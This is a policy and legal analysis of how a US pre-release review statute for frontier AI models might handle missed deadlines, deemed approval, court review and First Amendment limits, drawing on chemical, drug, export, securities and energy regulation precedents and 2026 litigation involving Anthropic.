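The choice matters most when the office is short of staff. Suppose developers submit 43 models a year, as in the earlier staffing example, but the office can finish only 36 reviews. If silence means approval, about seven models a year are released without a finished review. If developers must instead wait for a decision, the backlog grows by about seven models a year. After three years, every new submission waits behind 21 models, or seven months of work.

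### New chemicals before and after 2016

American chemical law has tried both rules. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical, and could start when the 90 days ended unless the EPA acted. Since an amendment took effect on June 22, 2016, the EPA must make a finding on the risk of every new chemical before anyone can manufacture it.

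Under the old rule, the EPA made formal findings on about 20% of submissions and dropped the other 80% from review, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Companies filed 40,151 premanufacture notices, the standard application, between 1979 and the change. The EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* lists 1,729 consent orders, 1,557 rules limiting new uses and 2,082 notices that companies withdrew in the face of action, which together equal about 13% of the notices filed. For fiscal years 2013 to 2015, the figure is about 35%, so the EPA was probably already getting stricter before the law changed.

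Between the amendment and November 2025, the agency completed 2,357 notices of all kinds. By EPA's count, companies withdrew 489 of them and the agency restricted or blocked 1,078, together about two thirds of the total. The categories don't exactly match the older ones, but that mismatch can't explain such a large increase.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the delays. This table uses data on premanufacture notices from GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). The last column is calculated from the report's counts of decisions.

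| Year finished | Within 90 days | After more than 180 days | Restricted or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 53% | 88% |
| 2018 | 3% | 89% | 73% |
| 2019 | 14% | 69% | 18% |
| 2020 | 8% | 70% | 45% |
| 2021 | 6% | 71% | 58% |

The EPA didn't permanently ban a single one of these chemicals. It restricted them through conditions, demands for data and delay. The share it restricted also swung from 88% to 18% in two years under the same statute, so how officials read the law mattered as well as the default. (Part of that swing is a matter of labels, since GAO counts a chemical as unrestricted even if a separate rule limits its new uses.)

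The EPA has never cleared its queue. It had 334 notices under review when the law changed and about 600 by January 2017. It then cut the number to about 150, according to *EPA Confirms It Will Regulate Most New Chemicals*, from the law firm Wiley. By May 28, 2026, 416 of 453 pending reviews were past 90 days and 307 were more than a year old, according to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026). The council represents the industry, but independent counts are similar. The total on June 1 was 571, including applications for exemptions, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

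### How much of this the default explains

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a group of 135 notices that companies filed under the old law and the EPA judged under the new one. By September 2016, the agency had cleared 22 and reached an interim finding against 84, according to its *Day 90 Report* (2016). So 79% of the 106 notices with findings were heading for restrictions, whereas the EPA used to drop about 80% of submissions from review.

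But Congress had changed much more than the default. The EPA now had to consider reasonably foreseeable uses that the company didn't intend. It also had to act whenever it lacked the information to judge a chemical, where previously it would have dropped the case. Of 199 pending cases in which it recommended an order, 43 rested only on foreseeable uses and 12 only on missing information, so the new tests alone account for at least a quarter of those recommendations.

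The agency also had to restart the pending reviews and make about five times as many formal findings, while its funding stayed roughly level for more than six years. In June 2022 the new chemicals division had two human health assessors. Lower demand didn't solve the problem. The fee rose from $2,500 to $16,000 in October 2018, and notices in 2019 fell to about half the 2018 rate, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Tracking Progress* (2023).

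The EPA has the same 90 days to review a new engineered microorganism, and a company that wants to sell one must also keep waiting if the agency misses the deadline. Yet the EPA finished between 73% and 97% of these reviews on time in each year from 2017 to 2021, and it restricted only one microbe in the period GAO covered. So a waiting rule doesn't make an office slow when the cases are manageable. When the office is slow for other reasons, the rule determines who bears the delay, and since 2016 that has been the applicant.

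If the EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the applicant's fee. In practice, companies agree to suspend the clock, presumably because a rushed reviewer can find the information insufficient and impose an order. The submitters of all 291 cases still undecided in September 2016 had asked for a suspension. EPA officials told GAO that they don't consider the deadline missed in such cases, and a search of six years of records found only 22 late decisions without a suspension. A drafter who relies on a refund should expect AI developers to agree to suspensions too, and a frontier developer wouldn't notice a $16,000 refund anyway.

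Suspensions were also common under the old default, covering 199 of the 334 notices pending in June 2016, although a snapshot of pending cases overstates the share of slow ones. Approval by silence needs limits on consent to delay, such as the single written extension proposed for the review clock, or officials will use suspensions to get around it too.

Whether the change was worth it depends partly on what the old system let through. The Environmental Defense Fund thought the law was meant to produce more restrictions (EDF, 2017). Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so delay can prolong exposure to older hazards. In a Chemical Processing article, Bennett of the watchdog group PEER blamed delays on a shortage of scientists and poor information from companies.

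Fewer chemicals reached production after 2016, but it is hard to tell how many fewer. Bloomberg Law's *New Chemicals Under New TSCA* reports a fall from roughly 50% of notified chemicals to around 20%. That exaggerates the drop, because the more recent chemicals had had less time to reach production. Comparing notices filed in the same year is fairer. Among chemicals with notices filed in fiscal 2014, 47% of those whose review was completed under the old law had reached production by May 2018, against 33% of those whose review the EPA restarted under the new one. However, any notice still pending after two years was probably a difficult one.

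House Republicans tried a milder remedy in January 2026. Their draft would make it harder for the EPA to ask for more time (Borst, 2026, *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*). It would also require the agency's head to explain each missed deadline in a written notice, without delegating the task (Hill Heat, 2026). That would embarrass a slow agency without giving the applicant an answer. Congress put the changes off until after the midterms.

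For AI, the most worrying part of the old chemical system is that the EPA dropped cases for lack of information. Companies didn't have to run safety tests before filing, so the EPA often had to estimate a chemical's toxicity from its structure and similar substances. Deemed approval is much safer if the developer has to submit the listed test results before the review period begins.

### Drug trials, encryption and stock exchange rules

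Other American regimes still treat silence as consent. Under the FDA's 30-day rule, for example, a drug's first trial can begin if the agency raises no objection in that time. But once the agency imposes a clinical hold, the trial stays stopped if the agency says nothing. An AI statute should therefore set the default for each stage separately, so that a fourteen-day hold lapses if officials say nothing.

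Encryption exports show how pausing the clock can weaken approval by silence. A company selling certain encryption products asks BIS to classify them, and it can generally export them 30 days after submitting the request, even if BIS hasn't answered. But BIS can put the request on hold to get more information or check the classification, and days on hold don't count, so how well the deadline protects the exporter depends on the limits on those holds.

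The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) faces a stricter deadline when it reviews rules proposed by stock exchanges. It has 45 days, extendable to 90, to approve a proposal, reject it or open formal proceedings. Even with proceedings, it must decide within 240 days of publishing the proposal, or the law treats the rule as approved. When Congress tightened these provisions in 2010, it also provided that if the SEC is slow to send a proposal for publication, the time is counted from the day the exchange posted it on its website.

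### Silence between agencies

Executive Order 12981, which Bill Clinton signed in 1995, applies the same idea inside the government. The Commerce Department refers export license applications to departments such as State, Defense and Energy. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. When the departments disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees with short deadlines and can reach the president.

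The exporter still can't ship until Commerce issues the license. The rule stops another department from blocking an application by ignoring it, but it does nothing when Commerce itself is slow, which helps explain why license times averaged 62 days in 2025.

An AI review office that borrows experts from other agencies needs a similar rule:

> An agency the Secretary consults has ten business days to object in writing and name its grounds. If it does not, the Secretary must proceed as if it had no objection.

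Approval by silence is risky because the agency that doesn't answer may be the only one that understands the danger. The office should record which agencies didn't answer, so that the Secretary knows when a file contains no objections only because nobody reviewed the model.

### What courts can review when nobody decided

A court normally reviews an agency's decision by examining the agency's reasons. When a model is approved by silence, the agency gives no reasons, and two cases show how much that matters.

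In the first case, Verizon asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to stop applying some rules to its broadband services. By law, such a petition "shall be deemed granted" if the FCC doesn't deny it in time. The commissioners split two to two, the deadline passed, and the petition was granted. Verizon's competitors sued, but the D.C. Circuit held in *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2007) that it had no FCC action to review, because Congress had granted the petition. The competitors warned that an agency could now avoid the courts by not acting. The judges answered that Congress had designed the system that way, and acknowledged that they would lack jurisdiction in what might be "the hardest cases".

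In the second case, which involved more money, a 2014 auction raised the cost of reserving power plant capacity in New England from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion. Two FERC commissioners wanted to examine whether anyone had abused market power and two would have approved the prices, so the prices took effect after 60 days. In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016), the D.C. Circuit again found no decision to review and said that only Congress could fix any unfairness.

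In 2018 Congress let courts review rates that take effect through the silence of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). If FERC lets a rate take effect because its members are tied two to two or because it lacks a quorum, the law now treats the silence as an order accepting the rate. Each commissioner must also file a written explanation. In *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), the first decision to use the amendment, the Third Circuit read the commissioners' statements as part of the record, applied the usual deferential standard and upheld the outcome. Approval by silence can therefore survive judicial review.

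An AI statute can't simply copy this text. It covers ties and missing quorums, while a single Secretary would more likely stay silent because of workload or to avoid blame. A drafter can keep the idea and change the trigger:

> If the review period ends without a decision, the developer may release the model in the form and with the safeguards described in its submission. This clearance counts as a final decision by the Secretary. Within five business days, the Secretary must sign and publish a statement listing the tests completed, their results and the reason for the missed deadline.

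Sensitive results can go in a classified annex. Having one signatory avoids the kind of dispute that arose at FERC, where Commissioner James Danly objected to agency lawyers defending in court a position the commission had considered but not adopted (Danly, in *Statement of Commissioner James P. Danly*).

Indian gaming law also uses approval by silence, but it is a worse template for AI review. Agreements between states and tribes take effect if the Interior Secretary does not act within 45 days, but "only to the extent" that they comply with the statute. The D.C. Circuit held that this wording obliges the Secretary to reject unlawful agreements and lets courts review whether the Secretary has done so. Similar wording in an AI statute would clear a model only if no ground for blocking it applied, so the developer could never be sure that its clearance was valid.

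Letting courts review approval by silence has a drawback for developers, because critics could challenge it as they can already challenge an express approval. In August 2026, for example, two groups challenged the EPA's approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson (2026), in *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). But such suits would rarely succeed under a presumption of approval. The challenger would have to show that officials had proof of a listed danger and still let the deadline pass, and courts most need to be able to hear cases of that kind.

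### Tacit approval in Europe

The European Union's Services Directive of 2006 makes tacit approval the default for permits to provide a service. If an authority doesn't answer in time, the applicant gets the permit. Authorities can extend the deadline once, and must give reasons. Governments can set a different rule where an overriding public interest justifies it, and they have done so widely.

France adopted the broadest formal rule. For more than a century, silence from a French authority had generally meant refusal. A law of November 2013 reversed this, so that two months of silence normally means acceptance. It took effect for central government a year later and for local authorities in 2015. The law excludes requests for money and cases where tacit approval would endanger national security or public order, and the government can add exceptions by decree. It issued dozens of these decrees,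 and the exceptions outnumbered the roughly 1,200 procedures the new rule initially covered.

An AI review aimed at cyberattacks and biological weapons would probably fall within the French exception for national security. Supporters of licensing can fairly point out that even France, which adopted tacit approval as a general principle, excluded this kind of risk. In a 2001 case against Belgium, the European Court of Justice likewise found tacit permits incompatible with environmental directives that require authorities to examine each project individually.

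France shows how to make tacit approval usable. An applicant can ask for a certificate that the approval exists, and third parties can challenge the approval in court like any other decision. There are few good measurements of whether these laws made officials faster, so Europe is better evidence of where governments are willing to treat silence as approval than of the effects of doing so.

### Refusals on the last day

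One objection to deemed approval is that it will produce more refusals, because an official running out of time can refuse a model to be safe. California's denials "without prejudice" of water certificates for dams worked much like this. The SEC also uses all the time its deadlines allow. In March 2017 it rejected a rule that would have allowed the Winklevoss brothers' bitcoin fund to trade, one day before the rule would have taken effect by default. The SEC explained its decision at length, however, so the timing alone doesn't prove that it refused just to be safe.

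Until a rule change in December 2024, a manufacturer could start making a chemical in small volumes if the EPA didn't deny it an exemption within 30 days. GAO's table, which also includes a much smaller exemption for low-exposure chemicals, shows 60 denials in 2017, four in the next three years combined and 64 in 2021. These swings fit changes in the agency's leadership and policy much better than they fit its workload. Reviews of ordinary notices were slowest in 2018, so that year should have had many denials if time pressure caused them, but it had one.

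Defensive refusals are easiest when the applicant has the burden of proof. An exchange must show that its proposed rule meets the law, so the SEC can refuse because the exchange hasn't convinced it. Under a presumption of approval, an unfinished review is no reason to refuse. The AI statute should make this explicit by treating a refusal without the required finding as no decision, so the model clears when the deadline passes. It could also bar officials from refusing on grounds missing from their day-20 draft findings, unless the evidence arrived later. The office should publish how many refusals it issues in the last three days of a review, because a cluster there would be an early sign of defensive refusals.

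A tired official may then write a weakly supported finding just to have one. A court can correct it later, but the developer will have lost weeks by then. The short hold for a named test is a more honest option.

### Models cleared because nobody was there

The more serious objection to deemed approval is that a dangerous model could be approved because the office had no staff to review it. An administration that dislikes review could also end it quietly by not hiring anyone. If developers instead had to wait for a decision, an administration hostile to AI companies could block their releases in the same way. Neither default protects the review system from a government that wants it to fail, but the harm from wrongly approving a model can be irreversible.

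So the default should depend on whether anyone can undo the release. If the deadline passes without a decision, hosted access could be approved, because the developer can withdraw it. A decision on publishing the weights would go automatically to the Secretary, who would have 14 more days. If the Secretary doesn't decide either, the developer could publish the weights unless the model crossed the capability threshold for biological weapons. Those few models would have to wait for a decision, which risks a backlog like the EPA's. A right to go to court after 30 days of waiting would at least keep the wait from being indefinite. A cautious drafter would apply the same rule to hosted access to those models.

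Independent testing is another safeguard. If an accredited laboratory must confirm the developer's main test results before submission, a model cleared by silence will still have been independently tested. Accreditation takes time to set up. Laboratories paid by developers may also be reluctant to report bad results, so the office should recheck a random sample.

The rule on emergency orders also needs an exception for silent clearances. Such an order should normally rest on evidence that is new since the review, but in these cases the review was never completed. For 30 days after a silent clearance, officials should be able to use evidence already in the file. They would have little to gain by missing the deadline on purpose, because the order would still expire after seven days unless they proved their case.

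The review needs a separate rule for government shutdowns. If a 30-day clock had kept running during the 43-day shutdown of 2025, any model submitted in the first 13 days would have been approved by default before the office reopened. Stopping the clock would instead have delayed every release. Merger review avoids both problems because its clock keeps running and the antitrust agencies keep enough staff at work to act on a dangerous deal.

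Fees can pay for that staff only if the authority to collect and spend them continues when government funding lapses. The EPA's power to charge chemical companies, which a law signed on September 2, 2026 extended, expires on December 11, the same day as the government's temporary funding, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). An AI statute should make the fee authority permanent, let the office carry over at least three months of income and designate its testers as staff who keep working during a shutdown. If the office still has to close, the review clock could pause for up to ten business days and then restart whether or not the office has reopened, except for models above the biological line.

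The office should publish a running list of models that cleared without a decision, and developers shouldn't be allowed to advertise those models as government-approved. If more than one in ten reviews in a quarter ends without a decision, the law could require the Secretary to ask Congress for more staff or a narrower trigger. Congress might ignore the request, but it would know how many reviews had ended this way before a dangerous model was released.

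## Court review and constitutional limits

Most lawsuits will come from developers whose models officials block. Their lawyers will probably argue that the whole review system violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech because it is a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts strongly presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. It is uncertain whether releasing a model counts as speech, but a drafter would have other reasons to include most of the protections that courts require for prior restraints.

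### Three safeguards from a film case

Ronald Freedman showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state conceded that the film would have received a license, but convicted him anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) reversed the conviction. The justices didn't forbid advance review of films, but they allowed it only with three safeguards:

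1. The censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film, and must either license it within a short fixed time or go to court to stop it.
2. Any restraint before the court rules must only preserve the status quo, for the shortest fixed period that lets a judge decide properly.
3. The final court decision must come promptly.

Maryland's film censorship board had no deadline, and an exhibitor who disagreed with its decision had to sue. In the only reported case with dates, the first court ruling came after four months, and the film was finally cleared on appeal after six. The state's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case, so exhibitors who could afford to appeal had good odds. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed to New York's procedure against obscene books as a faster model. It required a hearing one day after both sides had stated their positions and a ruling within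 two days of the hearing.

Most other states with film censors stopped censoring within two years of the ruling, but Maryland rewrote its law to comply and kept censoring films until 1981, according to MTSU's *Freedman v. Maryland*. A review system can therefore last a long time if its procedure is sound.

The narrow AI regime described so far meets some of these requirements:

| *Freedman* requirement | Matching clause | Remaining gap |
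|---|---|---|
| The government carries the burden of proof | Presumption of approval | Any class of weights for which the developer carries the burden |
| A license or a lawsuit within a short fixed time | 30-day clock with deemed approval | Officials can block by order, so the developer has to sue |
| A brief, fixed restraint before a ruling | 14-day hold; 7-day emergency order | A refusal lasts 12 months even if no judge has examined it |
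| A prompt final ruling | Court review of final decisions | The court has no deadline |

A drafter can close most of these gaps by making officials go to court for a refusal:

> The Secretary may refuse a release only by petitioning the court before the review period ends. The developer must then wait up to 21 days, after which it may release the model unless the court has found that a ground for blocking is more likely than not met. The court may extend the wait once, by 14 days, if it finds that the Secretary is likely to succeed.

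The clause allows an extension because supporters of licensing will object that a busy judge could let a dangerous model through. The caseload should be manageable, since the court would hear roughly two petitions a year if officials blocked models about as often as the FDA places cancer drugs on hold. Officials could still impose conditions and short holds by order, and the developer could sue.

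Later cases suggest that this clause may be more than the Constitution requires. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), about licenses for sexually oriented businesses, the leading opinion did not require the city to go to court, because city officials weren't judging the content of particular films and a business whose license was at stake had every reason to sue. An AI developer has at least as much reason to sue. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court required none of the *Freedman* safeguards for permits that don't depend on what anyone plans to say. Justice William Douglas, however, wrote in *Freedman* that no form of censorship is permissible, "no matter how speedy or prolonged it may be". A court that took this view of AI models would strike down any power to block them.

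### Is a model speech?

The closest precedents involve encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government required an export license. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that his source code, the version programmers read and write, was expression. It also found that the licensing rules lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards, because officials could delay some applications indefinitely and courts had no real power to review the outcome. The panel left open whether object code, the version a machine runs, is speech too. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a new ruling, so the decision isn't binding.

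In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected speech but said courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted the program's function rather than any idea it expressed. Mark and Scher point out that courts have often accepted this reasoning since, including in cases about nuclear reactor software and computer files for making guns.

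Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, because nobody reads trillions of parameters one by one and the weights work as instructions to a machine. They acknowledge the main objection, that a language model's function is to produce language. This makes its function much harder to separate from expression than that of a program that unlocks DVDs.

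Courts have said little about whether model output is protected speech. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court ruled on the question.

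Anthropic's 2026 lawsuits against the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply chain risk, concerned the company's public statements, not Claude's output. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for retaliating against critics (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). Under an AI review statute, officials likewise couldn't lawfully block a model to punish its developer's opinions, even if courts decided that models themselves aren't speech.

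Scholars disagree about how far the First Amendment protects AI outputs. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that it does protect them, because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source and because developers make editorial choices when they select training data and shape guardrails. Law professor Peter Salib argues the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. Mark and Scher take the middle view that the First Amendment protects text people create with a model, as an extension of the user's own speech, but gives the model no rights. They advise lawmakers to assume strong protection so that the law survives if courts agree with Barthold.

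### Why the wording of a ground affects the constitutional test

If releasing a model is speech, a court must then decide how strictly to examine the restriction. A law that targets particular content faces strict scrutiny, so it must serve a compelling interest and restrict little more than necessary. A law aimed at something other than content faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonable fit.

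A ground about "compromising networks without skilled human help" describes conduct, so there is a good chance that courts will apply the easier test. A ground about helping someone make a biological weapon is harder to separate from content, because the danger comes from instructions a person reads, but it is also where the government's interest is strongest. Mark and Scher compare it to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organizations, even without proof that an attack was imminent. They expect some courts to find loss of control too speculative. The Act should therefore include a severability clause, so that if a court strikes down one ground, the others stay in force.

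Barthold is less optimistic about AI regulation. In TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* (2026), he says that most current proposals restrict content and would fail strict scrutiny, leaving little room for valid ones. His examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on AI-provided expert advice. Both interfere with ordinary conversation much more than a review ground limited to serious cyberattacks would, but vague wording would make that ground more like those bans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said in an article on the website of the advocacy group Encode that regulators might avoid speech when they define a "safe" model along certain dimensions, but "at some point you might" get into it.

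The Supreme Court may also avoid deciding whether an AI review statute restricts speech. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it assumed without deciding that a law forcing TikTok's sale or shutdown restricted speech. It then applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, mainly because of the data a foreign adversary could collect. If a court treated an AI statute the same way, the evidence for each of the statute's grounds would matter more than arguments about whether machine output is speech.

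Conditions on approval may also raise a First Amendment problem. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, argues that Anthropic expresses values in creating Claude, so the government can't make it build a version with different ones. The argument extends a 2023 ruling that Colorado couldn't force a designer to create wedding websites she objected to. If the argument is right, an order to retrain a model's values is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than an order to add a separate classifier or vet customers. Drafters should prefer conditions that don't require changing the model's values where those would work.

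AI companies might challenge even the duty to hand over evidence in court. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state laws that require AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test. A duty to give reviewers test results in confidence should be easier to defend than a duty to publish them.

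### Hosted access and published weights

Customers with hosted access receive a model's answers but not its weights. If the government refuses to approve hosted access, customers lose those answers and have a strong argument based on their right to receive information. An order that blocks only the release of the weights leaves the same answers available through the developer's service. A court is therefore more likely to accept that order as a limited restriction, especially since nobody can withdraw published weights.

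Open-weight developers can reasonably reply that a hosted service doesn't let researchers study a model's internals or let users run the model privately. They could also compare posting weights to publishing a book and cite the test from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme with proper safeguards avoids that test, but a court might still apply it to an outright refusal.

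The government met that standard once, in 1979, when a judge stopped *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. The case is a good reason to keep the baseline comparison in every ground, because a restraint is hard to justify once the same capability is freely available.

Before June, the Commerce Department's view was that hosted access isn't an export. That is still the likelier reading, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, though handing over the weights probably counts as a "release" of technology. The department's best argument for treating hosted access as an export is that a foreign lab could distill the model by training its own on the answers. But the department's rules don't treat sharing object code with a foreigner inside the United States as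 an export, even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. The rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so export law may not cover published weights either.

### Evidence the developer can't see

Much of the evidence against a model will be classified, including the NSA's hacking benchmark. The leading case on secret evidence in this setting is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace the Navy used for training, and President Barack Obama ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit held that due process entitled Ralls to notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to reply, but not to the classified evidence. Ralls didn't get the wind farms back, and the parties settled in 2015.

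A developer that only hopes to release a model has a weaker due process claim than Ralls, which already owned its projects, unless a statute gives the developer a protected interest. People have such an interest in something officials must grant when set conditions are met, so a "shall clear unless" clause would probably create one. Mark and Scher consider due process a small obstacle overall, but advise regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. In a notification regime, a sensible starting point is the day the file is complete.

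The Supreme Court decided the TikTok case without using the classified evidence the government had filed. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this, warning that secret evidence raises constitutional concerns of its own. The government still won, so a strong public record can be enough. An AI statute should encourage officials to build one:

> With the draft findings, the Secretary must give the developer all the unclassified evidence and an unclassified summary of the rest. The developer's representatives may see the classified evidence if they hold the necessary clearance. If the developer has no cleared representative, the court must appoint a cleared lawyer to act for it.

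A useful summary gives the skill tested, the score and the test conditions. In the Zero Energy test, for example, a developer that didn't know about the setup error couldn't have raised it in its defense. Large labs have cleared staff, but a small lab like the maker of the hypothetical Cedar would need the appointed lawyer.

In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) lists a Pentagon determination dated March 3 that the company received on March 19. If the reasons for a seven-day emergency order took as long to arrive, the order would expire before the developer could answer them.

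### What ordinary court review covers

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court said in 1983 that a decision fails this test if the agency relies on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reaches a result too implausible to be a difference of expert opinion. If the June suspension had come under an Act that required a comparison with existing models, and officials had ignored Anthropic's evidence that weaker models found the same flaws, they would probably have lost a court challenge.

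But this kind of review is deferential. A judge asks whether a reasonable official could have reached the decision, and judges defer most to predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge. They are also cautious about overruling the government on security. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a parallel Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a different statute from the one in the California case. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might alter Claude to stop it doing national security work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the trade group CCIA argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain.

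Deferential court review can therefore undo part of a presumption of approval. Officials have to justify a refusal during the government's review, but in court the developer has to show that the refusal was unreasonable. The main practical benefit of the *Freedman* clause is that the government would have to ask a judge to block a release, and so would have to justify the refusal in court as well.

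A developer can also sue over unreasonable delay, though a suit rarely helps when deadlines are short. The D.C. Circuit sets no fixed limit on agency delay and weighs several factors, including any timetable Congress set. In a 2004 case, it ordered the federal energy regulator to answer a petition within 45 days, after more than six years of silence. An AI model might be obsolete before a judge found a delay unreasonable. Deemed approval is much faster, so delay suits mainly help the few models that must wait for an actual decision.

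Courts now defer less to agencies on what a statute means. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what the law means. If an AI Act uses the phrase "defended network" without defining it, a court may reject the Secretary's definition after the office has used it for a year. A precise definition in the Act would help protect both officials and developers from this risk.

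*Loper Bright* lets Congress leave some choices to an agency, and words like "reasonable" and "appropriate" often signal that it has, so an imprecise term like "unreasonable risk" may give officials more freedom than its drafter intended. Powers of great economic importance also need explicit authorization, as Mark and Scher stress. An Act meant to let officials stop an open-weight release should therefore clearly grant that power. *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, from which most export-control work is exempt, and a drafter should make sure that the AI statute doesn't copy that exemption.

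### Which court, and how fast

Anthropic's two lawsuits give a rough idea of how quickly courts act. One statute let the company go straight to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of notice, and it filed there on March 9 (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). On April 8 the judges refused to pause the supply-chain risk designation, although they thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They promised to work quickly and set arguments for May 19 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The decision came 200 days after filing, long enough for developers to release about 13 more frontier models at the recent pace of about 24 a year.

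The California trial court gave Anthropic temporary relief after 17 days and a final ruling after 171. The TikTok case took about seven months in the D.C. Circuit and another six weeks in the Supreme Court. An AI model may be out of date within a year, so a bill needs to do more than call for "expedited" review. It needs to set a deadline in days for the court to rule and specify what happens if the court misses it.

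Sending every case to one appeals court avoids conflicting rulings, and the D.C. Circuit knows agency law well and regularly handles classified material. But appeals judges work from a written record and don't normally hear witnesses, so they would struggle to decide whether a test network resembles a real one.

Some drafters would prefer a specialist court, which could include judges with technical training, as Germany's patent court does. But a new court takes years to set up, and the people who appear before it most may come to influence it. Congress created a Commerce Court in 1910 to review railroad regulation and abolished it three years later, partly because critics thought it favored the railroads. An AI court would also hear very few cases, because the review would produce perhaps two refusals a year.

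A cheaper option is to give ordinary judges technical help. The court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance can already appoint outside advisers with security clearances, including technical experts. An AI statute could have a trial judge in Washington review refusals to approve a release. The judge would choose an adviser from a standing list and hear the testers in person. The D.C. Circuit would hear appeals from that judge, as well as challenges to less severe orders. The adviser should answer questions in writing, and both sides should be able to respond, because an expert who briefs the judge privately could end up deciding the case. It would be hard to find advisers who don't work for a lab or the government, since the field is small.

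### Who may sue

A developer can challenge a decision to block its model, and *Freedman* suggests that it might not have to submit the model first. The Supreme Court let a film exhibitor challenge the whole licensing scheme even though he had never applied for a license and would have received one. A small open-weight developer could therefore challenge an AI review law as soon as it takes effect, so the safeguards need to be in the original text.

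Customers can sue too. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June suspension, had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It argued in its complaint that competitive ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact" (quoted in The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week after the suit, Fox Business reported. Courts often dismiss a challenge as moot once the order has ended. They make exceptions when the government could easily repeat what it did, or when such orders always end too soon for a ruling, but a plaintiff can't count on these exceptions. The Act could let a developer claim a modest fixed payment for an unlawful block, because a live claim for money keeps the case going after the order ends.

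People who think officials should have blocked a model are in a much weaker position to sue than people who want it released. A federal court will hear a case only from someone with a concrete injury, and a general fear of AI misuse isn't one. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a challenge to the FDA's rules on an abortion pill because the doctors who sued neither prescribed nor used it. A year later, by contrast, it let shops that wanted to sell a vaping product join a suit over the FDA's refusal to approve it.

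The Constitution requires plaintiffs to show an injury, which makes it hard to challenge a model's clearance in court. This reinforces the presumption of approval, perhaps more than some legislators would like, and Congress can't change it by letting anyone sue. Congress could name plaintiffs with a better claim, such as a hospital that has already been attacked with the help of a cleared model. A rival developer might also show a competitive injury, but would have an obvious reason to sue just to cause delay. So a challenge to a clearance shouldn't stop the release unless a judge finds that the challenge will probably succeed.

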